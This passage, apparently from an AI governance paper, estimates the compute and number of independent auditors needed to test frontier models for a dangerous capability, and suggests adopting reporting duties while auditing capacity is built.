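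Further training is the most demanding step. Using 0.01 per cent of the compute in a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run takes about 7,000 GPU-hours. For a strong open-weight model, this would take about two-thirds of the monthly reserve proposed earlier for auditors on an 80-chip cluster. For a closed model, the developer has to supply the compute, and the law should state how much.

Auditors are the tighter constraint. If six developers each submitted 19 models a year and each test took three people two weeks, testing for this one danger would require about 13 full-time auditors. Testing only models that differ substantially from the last one could reduce the number of auditors to a few, but someone independent has to decide which differences are substantial. The reporting duties and the default need very little of either resource, so a government could adopt them while it trains the auditors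 and builds the tests.
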